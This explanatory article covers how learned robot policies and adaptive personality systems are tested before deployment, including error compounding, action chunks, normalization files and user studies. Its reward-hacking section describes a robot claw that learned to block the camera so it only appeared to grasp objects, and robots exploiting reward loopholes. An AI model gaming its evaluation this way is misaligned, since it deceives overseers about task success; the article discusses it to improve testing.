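# Testing and specifying the behaviour of adaptive learning robots before deployment

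## What are adaptive learning robots, and what does it mean to test one before deployment?

An adaptive learning robot learns its skills from data, whereas older robots followed a program that an engineer had written step by step. It can also keep changing after delivery. The change may be large, as when the maker sends out a newly trained version of the control software, or slight, as when the robot starts holding parts a little further away from one particular worker because she kept stepping back. Testing such a robot before deployment means running it through a chosen set of situations, in simulation or on the physical machine, and judging from the results whether it is fit to work among people. That judgement is difficult because a tester normally compares what a machine does with a description of what it should do, and nobody has written a full description of a skill learned from data.

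### Scripted arms and learned policies

A classic industrial arm repeats a fixed program. An engineer enters the positions, speeds and order of the movements, and the arm performs them the same way whether or not the workpiece is there. Gotlieb, Marijan and Spieker, in *Testing Industrial Robotic Systems*, describe the early machines as simple pick-and-place systems without any sensing, and note that factories cage conventional robots or place them at a safe distance from people. This makes testing easier, because the tester can read the program and the fence protects people from much that the program doesn't account for. Fixed arms are less suitable for small manufacturers. According to *New Labor Clocks In*, a City News Service report on humanoid robots in Chinese factories, a fixed arm can finish a cycle in 10 seconds, but firms that keep switching production cannot adapt it directly after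 a tool change, and many of them still load their machines by hand.

Instead of a script, a learning robot has a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into its next action. The policy is usually a neural network, a large mathematical function whose numerical parameters are set by training. There may be billions of these parameters, and an engineer can inspect them all and still not know what the robot's arm will do when somebody reaches across it. As Gotlieb and colleagues put it, the behaviour of such robots is "learnt instead of being carefully specified", so the tester does not know the precise expected behaviour in advance. Unscripted behaviour here means behaviour that results from training or adaptation and that no builder wrote down. It can be harmless, useful (such as a better grip that no one demonstrated) or dangerous (such as a swing of the arm into a worker's head).

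### An invented example: the handover robot

An invented example, the handover robot, will make most of what follows easier to understand. It has a wheeled base and one arm, and it hands parts to a worker at a factory assembly station. It learned this task from demonstrations. It makes 200 handovers a day, each taking about one minute and 200 control steps. In each control step the robot senses and acts once, so it acts every 0.3 seconds, or about 40,000 times a day.

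The robot also adapts three settings to each worker: its pace, the distance it tries to keep, and its persistence, meaning how readily it keeps offering a part that the worker has not taken. These settings are controlled by an adaptive personality system, which is software that gives a robot a consistent manner and changes that manner in response to the people it deals with.

### How a robot learns

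In imitation learning, people perform the task and the robot learns to do likewise. Usually they do so by teleoperation, steering the robot itself from a distance while it records what its sensors register and which commands it receives. Training then adjusts the policy until the recorded commands become as probable as possible under it. *RL²-VLA* (2026), a paper on steering robot policies, gives the objective in a form that comes to this:

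maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ)

Here π is the policy, o is an observation from the recordings, ℓ is the instruction in words, and a is the short run of actions that the demonstrator chose at that moment. Once a general model exists, it can learn a new task from little data. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) point to several systems that adapt with about 50 demonstrations. The formula has no term for safety, so any care the handover robot takes around a worker's fingers is learned from the demonstrators.

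In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a score instead of examples. It tries something and receives a reward or a penalty, and training shifts the policy towards the actions that earned more over the whole attempt. Formally, training maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Developers now combine reinforcement learning with learning from examples on physical robots. RECAP, a training method that Kadam and Parsa describe, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from an expert who stepped in. Its developers used it to train robots that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled boxes. In the most difficult jobs, the robots got through over twice as much work per hour as before and failed about half as often, though the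 method still needed the experts.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) apply the term only to models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes systems that pick from a set of ready-made skills. Developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on robot data. The name dates from RT-2, a 2023 model. According to Kadam and Parsa, most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, and one well-known model, π0, learned from about 10,000 hours of robot data. Networks of this size are slow. OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, makes about six predictions a second on a desktop graphics card. Most recent VLAs for handling objects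 therefore predict a chunk of future actions at once, which the robot carries out before the next prediction takes over. For a tester, this raises the question of what happens when the worker moves her hand halfway through a chunk.

VLAs are no longer the only way for a general model to control a robot arm. In October and November 2026 Google introduced two models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, that plan the task and then write and run control code. Kadam and Parsa mention them but don't review them, because Google has published no details of the method. In principle a person could read this code, unlike a network's parameters. But the model writes it for the task at hand, so unless the maker adds a check, the arm may move before anyone has read the code.

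### Three time scales of change

Training before delivery is the slowest and most thorough kind of change. It is also the easiest to test, because the maker has the finished policy in the laboratory and can keep it unchanged during testing. A policy whose parameters no longer change after delivery is called a frozen policy, but the robot's behaviour can still vary. The same network produces different movements in front of a different worker, and some systems accept spoken or written corrections from users while they run. Hi Robot, one of the models in the survey by Kadam and Parsa, is an example.

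A robot adapts to an individual user on site, over days or weeks, without the maker's engineers present. In the handover robot, the network stays fixed and only the settings for pace, distance and persistence change. These changes are modest, but two robots that were identical when they left the factory can behave quite differently after a month with different workers. Testing only the delivery settings would miss how both robots behave by then, so the tests have to cover the whole range that the settings can reach.

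Software updates replace part or all of the policy at once. Gotlieb and colleagues explain that makers need them because the conditions a robot meets drift away from its training data and its errors increase, so makers have to monitor the drift and retrain frequently. An update can change a lot, as NVIDIA's GR00T N1 line of models for humanoid robots shows. Kadam and Parsa report that, over the line's four releases, the commands changed from absolute targets to movements relative to the robot's current state. The latest version, N1.7, added 20,000 hours of video filmed from a person's viewpoint to the training data and increased the number of actions predicted at a time from 16 to 40. Only the first release has a paper; the others have release notes. A factory that had approved N1 and then installed N1.7 would need to treat the robot as new for testing purposes, even though its hardware was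 the same.

### Where learned robots work in 2026

Humanoid robots draw the most attention, and their numbers have grown fast from a low base. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that shipments quadrupled during the year and that most of the machines are still in laboratories and showrooms. City News Service gives figures for China alone of about 18,000 units in 2025 and an expected 62,500 in 2026. Bank of America projects 90,000 worldwide, according to Entrepreneur en Español's *Los robots humanoides están por llegar al trabajo*.

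The robots that do work in production have narrow jobs. Figure 02, a humanoid, spent over 1,250 hours positioning sheet metal for welding during an eleven-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, according to Entrepreneur en Español. Digit, from the American firm Agility Robotics, has reportedly moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Most larger deployments are still only planned. The British company Humanoid told Reuters, in *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026), that it expects to place 1,000 to 2,000 robots with the German industrial supplier Schaeffler by 2032. The first are due at two German sites between December 2026 and June 2027 and will start by handling boxes.

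The fullest account of such work concerns ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel hub bearings, where about a dozen Kuavo humanoids have been loading parts for a year. City News Service reports that they have run for around 1,000 hours and loaded over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98 percent. A loading cycle takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds and a skilled worker about 15. At the robots' speed, 60,000 parts take roughly 600 hours, so the 1,000 hours are probably the total for all the robots. Each would then have run for less than 100 hours in a year, which is closer to a long trial than to regular production use. If the handover robot had a 98 percent success rate, it would still fail four times a day.

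It is harder to establish how far such robots act on their own. Control ranges from full teleoperation, where a person makes every movement, to a policy that runs unattended, and learning with expert interventions falls in the middle. Counts of parts and hours don't show how often a person took over. Remote computing is also different from remote operation. Some VLAs run on a remote server and send commands to the robot, which then depends on a connection even though no person is steering it. One such navigation system, in the survey by Kadam and Parsa, tolerates delays of up to six seconds and uses a small network on the robot to adjust the commands. Moving among pedestrians, it reached its goal without a collision in 85 percent of trials. A buyer who wants to know whether a robot is autonomous should ask who or what makes each decision, and what the robot does when the connection fails.

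### What a test can decide

Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026), in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, surveyed 247 papers on the testing of robot software and set them against the established theory of software testing. On the definition they adopt, testing means running a program on a finite set of cases, selected from a usually infinite range of possible inputs, and comparing its behaviour with what the tester expects. Each case has four parts. Their running example is a restaurant robot, and one of its test cases goes as follows:

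- Precondition: the robot is on, knows that it is in the kitchen area, and has loaded a map of the restaurant.
- Input: a command to drive to Table 3.
- Expected outcome: it plans a path free of collisions, avoids obstacles that appear on the way, and never exceeds 0.8 metres per second.
- Postcondition: it stops within 0.3 metres of the table and signals that the task is complete.

The expected outcome of a test comes from the specification, a statement of what the robot must and must not do that is precise enough to judge the test by. One requirement for the restaurant robot, that it keep below 0.8 metres per second, can be checked against a speed log. Another, that it "shall not crash into people", is harder to judge because people could disagree about whether brushing a sleeve is a crash. For the handover robot, a plain ban on contact would be useless, since a worker who takes a part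 from the gripper may well touch the robot.

Verification checks whether the robot meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right. For example, a specification might require a handover robot to keep offering a part until the worker takes it. The robot does this in every test and passes verification. Then, while a worker has both hands inside a fixture, it moves a metal bracket towards her face. Only validation, which tests the whole system with the people who will use it, could have shown that the specification was wrong.

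Testing also requires a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether each run passed. This is trivial for a calculator, but Chur and colleagues list it among the open challenges for robots, because several responses to one situation can all be correct and the boundary between correct, acceptable and incorrect behaviour is unclear. For example, the handover robot may approach from the left or the right, and it may wait or come back later. An oracle that accepts only the demonstrated approach will fail good runs.

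Three more terms come from safety engineering. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a sharp-edged part in a moving gripper. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so a part that often drops harmlessly onto the bench may pose less risk than one that very rarely hits an eye. How often the robot is used also matters, because at 200 handovers a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 handovers will occur every 50 working days on average. The operating domain is the set of places, people, objects and conditions that the maker intends the robot for and tests it in. For the handover robot, that might be one assembly hall, trained adults and a fixed list of parts, and a school group touring the factory would fall outside it.

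Laboratory tests can easily miss part of that domain. When the Kuavo robots first arrived at ZhaoFeng, they could not hold parts steadily and needed about 15,000 rounds of grasp training. City News Service reports that a success rate above 95 percent is feasible in the laboratory, but the developers had to keep refining the data to maintain that rate on the production line, where there were oil stains on the floor, people walking about and changing light.

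Chur and colleagues found that roboticists' testing is often ad hoc and dependent on the developers' experience. Among the papers on test environments, 43 dealt with simulation and 13 with real-world testing. Most of the work examines the complete robot late in development, when a failure is hard to trace to its cause. They found no robotics papers on boundary value analysis, a standard technique that tries values just inside and just outside a limit, although it is well suited to limits such as a speed cap of 0.8 metres per second. These counts cover only publications, and companies may do better in private. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, with much less on software security or the standards a robot would have to meet.

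## How does learning give a robot behaviour that nobody scripted?

Unscripted behaviour arises in at least four ways. Small errors in copying demonstrations can grow, a reward can reinforce the wrong result, a general model can carry over abilities and faults from its web training data, and settings stored outside the network can change how the network's outputs move the arm.

### Small errors that grow

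A policy trained by imitation learns only from situations its demonstrators got into. Suppose the handover robot grips a bracket two millimetres off centre. The bracket hangs slightly crooked, so the camera image no longer quite matches any recording. The robot's next action is then less reliable and may tilt the bracket further. Skilled demonstrators rarely grip badly, so the recordings hold few examples of a recovery.

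Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as follows:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here J(π) is the robot's expected total cost for one task, J(π*) is the demonstrator's, and T is the number of steps. The error rate ε is how often the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's in the situations the demonstrator encountered. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is to assign a cost of 1 to each step where the robot departs from what the demonstrator would have done, so the demonstrator's own cost is 0.

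For the handover robot, T is 200. If ε is 0.001, the policy matches its demonstrators in 99.9 percent of steps, and without compounding it would average 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 wrong steps per handover. With compounding, the bound allows up to 200² × 0.001 = 40. Over a day of 200 handovers, or 40,000 steps, the totals are 40 wrong steps without compounding and up to 8,000 with it.

The figure of 40 describes the worst case, in which all the errors fall at the start. Since ε is an average over the 200 steps, the same 0.001 could come from a policy that, on the recordings, gets the first step wrong one time in five and every later step right. If the robot never recovers from that error, it loses all 200 steps in a fifth of its handovers, or 40 steps per handover on average. If the errors were spread evenly over the task, it would lose about half as many, and a robot that recovers by itself would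 lose hardly any. But Ross and colleagues point to problems where the loss does grow with the square of T, so a high score on the recordings is little evidence that the robot will perform well when it acts on its own.

Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The trained policy runs the robot, a demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the robot reaches, and the developers add these answers to the data and train again. The bound then becomes roughly J(π*) + uTε, where ε now counts errors in the robot's own situations and u is the most that one wrong action can add to J if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. If a demonstrator could always repair a bad grip within five steps, the handover robot's 40 would shrink to 5 × 200 × 0.001 = 1. But some mistakes can't be repaired, such as dropping the bracket into the machine. In that case u may be as large as T, and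 the bound again grows with T². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions, even if it can query the demonstrator during training.

The analysis so far treats each action as either right or wrong. This suits a video game better than a robot arm, whose commands are continuous numbers, because a learned command almost never matches the demonstrator's exactly. If every mismatch counted as an error, ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) measured errors by their size instead and obtained a harsher result. The error of the running robot can exceed the error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, even when the demonstrator is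 smooth and consistent and the machine damps small disturbances by itself. For example, if each step enlarged a deviation by 5 percent, a deviation of a hundredth of a millimetre would grow to 17 centimetres after 200 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues' proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current observation, with at most a fixed amount of randomness added. They also write that sufficiently varied demonstrations help avoid the problem, as do more complex policies, including the chunked ones that most VLAs now use.

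### What chunks change

Developers adopted chunks partly because large networks are slow, but *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) shows another benefit. While a chunk runs, the policy does not observe the results of its own errors, so it cannot react to them badly. Meanwhile, a simple low-level controller keeps pulling the arm towards the commanded positions, and the deviation fades. The paper proves that if deviations fade in this way and the chunks are long enough, the robot's error during the task stays within a constant multiple of the policy's error on the recordings, however long the task. Fairly short chunks are enough, but the robot has to carry them out, because predicting ten actions and executing only one does not give this guarantee.

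The proof also fails for machines that need constant correction, such as a humanoid keeping its balance. For these, Zhang and colleagues recommend disturbing the robot during part of the demonstrations while recording the action the demonstrator intended, so the data include recoveries.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, doubt that compounding errors are the main reason why it helps to execute actions in chunks, without new observations in between. They trained policies on four simulated tasks, including attaching a table leg and inserting a gear, and varied how many actions the robot executed before it took a new observation. Medium-length chunks worked best when the demonstrators were human, but observing after every action worked best when the demonstrator was scripted and its actions depended only on what the policy could observe. They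 attribute this difference to memory, because people pause, count and remember what they have already tried, whereas these policies received only the last two observations. In the table-leg task, compounding errors mattered a lot with 100 demonstrations but only a little with 200 or more.

Zhang and colleagues found that chunks helped on a tool-hanging task even without hidden memory, but they trained on 100 demonstrations or fewer, and Zeng and colleagues suspect that so little data inflated the effect. If so, both groups may be right, and which problem dominates depends on the amount of data. A robot that learns a new job from about 50 demonstrations could well be in the range where errors compound, unless its pretraining makes up for the shortage.

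Zeng and colleagues observed failures that nobody had scripted. One robot kept aligning itself above a table leg without ever gripping it. In a simulated kitchen, the arm approached a light switch, abruptly changed course for a knob and collided. Each movement resembled something in the demonstrations. A handover robot that learned from a demonstrator who waited two seconds for the worker to look up might never stop waiting, because the two observations it receives don't show how long it has already waited. A longer memory helped more than three rounds of expert corrections, which did not stop the endless aligning. With 1,000 demonstrations, policies that received 12 to 20 observations and took new ones within a few steps reached 93.2 percent success, compared with 90.6 percent for the best policy with a short memory. The gain in success is modest, but these policies also react sooner when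 something unexpected happens, which matters more next to a person.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning trains a robot to raise a score, which is only someone's attempt to measure the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task, and gives the example of a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without finishing the job.

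Suppose the handover robot's developers improve it in this way, giving it a reward of 1 when the gripper sensor registers that the part has gone and subtracting 0.002 per step to encourage speed. A proper handover takes 200 steps and earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Letting go of the part after 50 steps earns 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, wherever the part lands, so training will favour dropping it. The developers could give the reward only when the sensor registers a tug as the part leaves, but the robot might produce the same reading by pressing a bracket against the worker's glove.

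*AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a 2017 case in which researchers were training a robot claw to grasp objects. A person watching video from a single camera angle judged whether the claw was holding an object. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding it. A tester who relied on the same video would also have passed the robot.

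*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which experimenters gave a simulated robot a fault modelled on sensor failures in legged machines. Whenever the robot moved fast enough and its contact forces exceeded a threshold, the fault added a false bonus of ten times the contact force to the reward. A standard learning algorithm that received this bonus ended up worse on the true measure than one that did not. Because the fault was deliberate, the experiment does not show how often such faults occur by accident. A catalogue cited in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* is better evidence on that question, because it documents dozens of real cases in robotics, simulation and other reinforcement learning.

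In another of the simulated set-ups, random movements would hardly ever reach the loophole, and the learner typically found it only when its target happened to be in the same place. A policy could therefore behave well for much of its training and start exploiting the loophole late. Longer training may even make the problem worse. More demonstrations usually reduce copying errors, but more practice with a faulty reward makes a robot collect that reward more reliably. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging real measures of the task separately from the reward. For the handover robot, that could mean counting the parts that workers end up holding.

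### What a general model brings with it

A VLA usually has three parts, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026). An image encoder turns camera pictures into features, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the movement. The encoder and the language model have already been trained on web data. When developers then train the VLA on robot data, they often freeze the encoder or adjust it only lightly so that it keeps what it has learned.

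A robot can gain useful abilities that nobody taught it. If a demonstrator teaches it "hand over the bracket", its network may also connect "hand over the thing that holds the pipe" with the same object. Li, Yin and colleagues say that VLAs can adapt to unfamiliar objects and surroundings, and can do some rudimentary common-sense reasoning about physical interactions.

Faults arise in the same way. Web data contain biases and misinformation, and the language model remains vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Innocent changes of wording may also change how the robot moves. The policy takes both the instruction and the picture as input, so "pass her the bracket" and "give the bracket to her" are different inputs, and the training objective does not require the same movement for both. Lighting changes the camera image, and changing light was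 one of the difficulties for the Kuavo robots at ZhaoFeng.

In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of object position using a physical arm. π0.5, a later relative of π0, had to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt. The cube was on the left, in the middle or on the right of a row of three, and the belt stood still or moved at 2.5 or 5 centimetres per second. The original policy succeeded in 48.9 percent of trials over all nine combinations, but failed all five trials in the hardest one. Leaving that combination out of the test plan would have raised the reported success rate.

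The researchers then left π0.5 unchanged and trained a small extra network to choose the random noise from which it generates its movements. Success in the hardest case rose to 60 percent of 15 trials. This technique can only bring out movements that π0.5 can already produce, so it was already capable of the right movement when it was failing. It could also be capable of dangerous movements that a few dozen ordinary runs might never show. The number of trials is small, though, and results got worse in some of the other combinations. The experiment also does not separate what π0.5 learned in pretraining from what it learned from the conveyor demonstrations.

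### Same network, different movements

When a robot runs, it must rescale its network's outputs before it can use them as movement commands. This is because training works better when all quantities lie on a similar scale, so developers convert the recorded commands to a standard scale. The robot reverses the conversion using statistics from a data set, which are kept in a file outside the network. *Same Weights, Different Robot* (Tai, 2026) examined what happens when the robot loads the wrong file.

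For each direction of movement, the file holds two numbers. One is q01, the value below which 1 percent of the recorded commands lie, and the other is q99, below which 99 percent lie. If the network's output is z, the robot executes

a = q01 + z × (q99 − q01)

With wrong statistics in place of the correct ones, the command changes by

Δ = (wrong q01 − correct q01) + z × (wrong range − correct range)

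where the range is q99 − q01. The difference between the two q01 values shifts every command equally, and the difference between the ranges stretches or shrinks it. Suppose the correct values for the handover robot's movement towards the worker are −20 and 20 millimetres per step, and the wrong file has −20 and 40. An output of 0.5 should hold the arm still. With the wrong file, it moves the arm 10 millimetres towards her. If the output stayed the same, the arm would travel 10 centimetres in three seconds.

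Tai measured the effect in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of tasks. Tai took recorded demonstrations that had succeeded with the correct statistics and replayed them from the same starting positions with statistics from related data sets, the kind of file somebody might copy by mistake.

| Task suite | Successes with the correct statistics | Successes with the various wrong statistics |
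|---|---|---|
| Goal | 28 of 28 | 2 to 8 of 28 |
| Spatial | 26 of 26 | 0 to 4 of 26 |
| Object | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Long | 23 of 23 | 0 to 1 of 23 |

Smaller errors also reduced the number of successes. When Tai moved the Goal statistics a quarter of the way towards the most harmful wrong set, successes fell from 28 to 17, and at halfway they fell to 7. The gripper commands were the same throughout, so the failures came from the arm's movements.

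No VLA was running in these tests. A live policy would see through its cameras that the arm was off course, and might correct the error or make it worse. The results therefore show that a wrong file is enough to ruin a task, but not how often it would do so on a real robot. Although this could be considered an ordinary configuration mistake, Tai argues that whatever changes the commands reaching the controller is part of the policy, even if it is stored elsewhere. This view is more useful to a tester, because an approval that names only the network version would also cover the robot with the wrong file. Tai proposes recording the statistics file, the gripper convention, the control frequency and similar settings together with the network.

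Timing settings can matter as much. When Li, Han and colleagues raised the arm's execution rate on the fast belt from 20 to 30 actions per second, success for one variant of π0.5 rose from 13 to 93 percent of 15 trials. In another comparison, in which the arm executed ten actions per chunk, policies that stopped the arm to compute the next chunk succeeded in 20 percent of trials, while methods that computed it during the movement succeeded in 60 to 75 percent.

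Taking a new camera image and replanning more often did not always help. One version of the policy barely moved during the first actions of each chunk. When it replanned too soon, the scene had hardly changed, so it kept predicting the same slow start and made no progress. Long chunks can make the robot act on outdated images. If the handover robot executed ten actions per chunk, the last action would be based on an image almost three seconds old, and the worker's hand could have moved by then.

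### What could a tester foresee?

In imitation learning, a tester can search the recordings for gaps, such as missing recoveries from a bad grip, and for pauses whose reason no camera captured. Predicting which gaps the robot will encounter is much harder. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in some cases the demonstrations don't contain enough information to do so. Their proof uses two imaginary machines that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations it receives. Any simple policy that copies the demonstrator well will make small errors grow on one of the machines, and a tester can find out which one only by running the policy.

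Reward exploitation is harder to find in data collected beforehand, because the policy produces its own experience as it trains. Testers can read the reward formula, though, and one who looks for the easiest way to score would probably think of dropping the bracket but might not think of blocking the camera. To catch exploits that testers don't foresee, somebody has to watch actual runs and compare the reward with an independent measure.

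Pretraining is the least predictable of the four. Nobody can review web-scale data with one factory job in mind, and even someone who did would not know what the network had learned from it. Testers therefore need trials to find out what a VLA will do with an unusual phrase or an unfamiliar object. The conveyor results suggest that these trials need to cover combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately.

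A wrong statistics file leaves no trace in the training data, but it is the fault whose effects are easiest to predict. If someone has kept the correct file for comparison, the formula gives the exact change in every command before the arm moves. A large change is a reason to stop the deployment, but a small one rules out only this fault. The effects of timing are harder to calculate, so testing them would require running the handover robot, at first with nobody standing in front of it.

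## How do adaptive personality systems work, and how do they make behaviour harder to predict?

The handover robot has a frozen network, but its pace, distance and persistence keep changing because its adaptive personality system responds to the worker. Most such systems run in a loop. The robot senses what the person does, for instance by detecting on camera that she has stepped back. It then updates its internal state, a stored summary of how the interaction is going. Traits determine how much each event changes that state, and the maker may fix the traits or let them change too. The robot then chooses an action that suits the state and stores the outcome, so the next encounter starts from a slightly different state.

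The loop can go wrong even when every component works as designed, because the system can misread why the worker acted. She may have stepped back to reach for a screwdriver. If she takes a part only to stop the robot from offering it again, the system may record a success and become more persistent.

Makers accept this complication because no single manner suits everyone. Janowski, Ritschel and André (2022), in *Adaptive artificial personalities*, explain that some users prefer an artificial character similar to themselves while others prefer the opposite, and that the task also matters. They conclude that such systems need to adapt during use. Their commercial example is Olly, a home robot that the start-up EmoTech advertised for its adaptive personality more than for any other feature. That is the maker's claim, and a buyer would still need to know which behaviours change and by how much.

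### What changes inside the robot

The internal state can be as simple as one number. Tanevska, Rea and colleagues (2020), in *A Socially Adaptable Framework for Human-Robot Interaction*, gave the humanoid robot iCub a comfort level that rises when somebody interacts with it and falls when nobody does. Its camera detects faces, smiles and coloured toys, and sensors in its skin detect touch. In each cycle of the control loop, the comfort level C changes as follows:

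with contact: new C = (F + T + τ × old C) / (τ + 0.1)

without contact: new C = β × old C

F and T are the strengths of the visual and touch signals. τ starts at 500 and β at 0.998. When comfort falls to a lower threshold, iCub calls for attention. When it rises to an upper threshold, iCub turns away and ignores people for 20 seconds. The robot adapts by changing τ and β. After too much contact, the software adds 500 to τ so that comfort grows more slowly, and after too little, it raises β so that comfort fades more slowly. At first, iCub reaches the lower threshold after 1.5 minutes alone. After adapting twice to a person who neglects it, iCub takes 7.5 minutes to reach it.

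The published step for β, 0.005, can't be right because it would raise β to 1.003, and comfort would then grow while the robot was alone. A tester could catch this error with simple arithmetic, since the robot adapts only through C, τ and β.

The state of NICO, another humanoid, is harder to check. In *Affect-Driven Modelling of Robot Personality for Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions*, Churamani, Barros and colleagues (2020) gave it a mood that depends on the user's emotions. Every half second, a neural network uses the user's face and tone of voice to estimate how pleasant the emotion is (valence) and how intense it is (arousal). These estimates are rough. Their agreement with the reference labels was 0.75 for arousal and 0.53 for valence, where 1 would be perfect, and another network had generated those labels from faces alone.

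The system combines the estimates with a memory of the same user's earlier behaviour to form NICO's mood, which has its own valence and arousal. Two traits, together called the "Affective Core", bias this mood. The first is patience. The robot starts with a positive state that fades as e^(−kt), where t is the number of time steps and k is 0.01 for a patient robot and 0.08 for an impatient one. After 50 steps, the patient robot retains 61 percent of that state and the impatient one 2 percent. The second trait, learned from videos of strong or mild emotion, makes the mood more or less intense. When Churamani and colleagues ran the same 40 videos through the system with eight different cores, every core significantly changed the mood's valence or arousal. A tester who knew exactly what a user had done would therefore still need to know NICO's core to predict its response.

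NICO's mood affects how it plays the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. NICO proposes a split of 100 points, which the players can exchange for sweets. After each refusal, it asks for the reason and updates its mood while the person answers. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chooses a new offer based on the mood and the refused split. Training rewarded improvements in NICO's mood and offers that raised the person's share while leaving NICO more than half.

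The rules by which iCub and NICO choose actions stayed fixed while people used them. Scheunemann, Salge and Dautenhahn (2019), in *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, let the network that produces the movements change as well. Their robot was a toy ball that rolls by itself and senses only its own tilt, acceleration and rotation. Its learning rule increases predictive information, which measures how much past sensor readings reveal about future ones:

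predictive information = H(future) − H(future | past)

H stands for uncertainty. The first term is large when the readings vary a lot, and the second is small when earlier readings allow good predictions of later ones. The rule therefore favours varied movement that the robot itself can predict, though a person watching may not be able to. Without a camera, the robot can't distinguish a hand from a wall, so it adapts to people only as objects it bumps into.

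The state can also consist of sentences. In *Robot Character Generation and Adaptive Human-Robot Interaction with Personality Shaping* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a large language model runs most of the loop. The designers describe the robot's character with a few adjectives and a level for each of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use for people: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The model receives the user's words and estimated emotional state. It appraises the event, or judges what it means to those involved, and picks an action from a list that includes brewing a drink, fetching an object and dancing. It also summarises each interaction, and at the end of the day it condenses these summaries into general statements about what the user likes. The designers welcome some randomness in the choice of actions because it makes the robot appear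 to think for itself, but it also means that testers need to run each situation more than once.

### Does adaptation improve the interaction?

Tanevska and colleagues tested this most directly. Their 26 participants each spent 12 minutes with the adaptive iCub and 12 minutes with a version whose τ and β stayed fixed, and half met the adaptive version first. For four minutes in the middle of each session, they also had to work on a number puzzle. Ratings of closeness and likeability rose with time spent with the robot, regardless of which version participants met first. Most participants (77 percent) preferred the second session, whichever version it featured.

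People behaved differently with the two versions. Those who started with the fixed robot let its comfort reach a threshold noticeably more often in that session, and interacted much more during the puzzle once they had the adaptive one. Their puzzle scores were about the same with both. Adaptation may therefore have made the robot easier to interact with, though participants did not notice it. Only two of the 68 threshold events came from too much contact, so the study hardly tested how iCub adapts to people who interact too much.

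Scheunemann and colleagues expected people to find their adaptive robot more competent than a copy that started from the same network but had stopped learning. Sixteen people, mostly with a background in computer science, spent about ten minutes with each robot, and none of the eight ratings differed significantly. Participants tended to rate the copy as more intelligent and the adaptive robot as warmer, though in such a small group both differences could be chance.

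Some participants preferred the copy, which mostly rolled in circles, because its behaviour was stable and predictable. The researchers had set a high learning rate so that the adaptive robot could escape from a pit in the test area within 20 seconds, and they suspect that this rate made the robot too unpredictable. Participants may also have preferred the copy because it was less work. They had to stop the robot from rolling off an open table edge, and the copy approached that edge less often.

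Churamani and colleagues froze NICO's core to keep the comparison clean, so their study compared ready-made personalities. Each of 31 people played against NICO once without a core and once with one of two cores. One core made NICO patient and excitable, and the other made it impatient and subdued. The patient version met with an average of 9.35 refusals before a deal, and the impatient one with 8.33. Churamani and colleagues call this effect large, but each average has a standard error of more than one refusal, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People rated the patient robot as more persistent and the impatient one as more generous and altruistic. These were three of the ten traits tested, and with that many tests, chance alone might produce one such difference. People's general impression of the robot hardly changed. NICO reached a deal slightly more often without a core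 (90 percent) than with either of the two cores (87 and 80 percent).

Some participants also influenced NICO to some extent by arguing forcefully, and others by smiling a lot and asking for more points. A robot that responds to emotional signals will also respond when people produce them on purpose.

Tang and colleagues have not yet run a user study. One of them played Ella, a student during exams, opposite a simulated kitchen robot with three different personalities. This shows what the system can produce, but not whether other people would like it. Memory changed the robot's responses in these scenes. When Ella announced that her professor had "curved" the exam, meaning he had raised the marks, the robot with memory celebrated, while a version without it offered sympathy as if somebody had rejected her.

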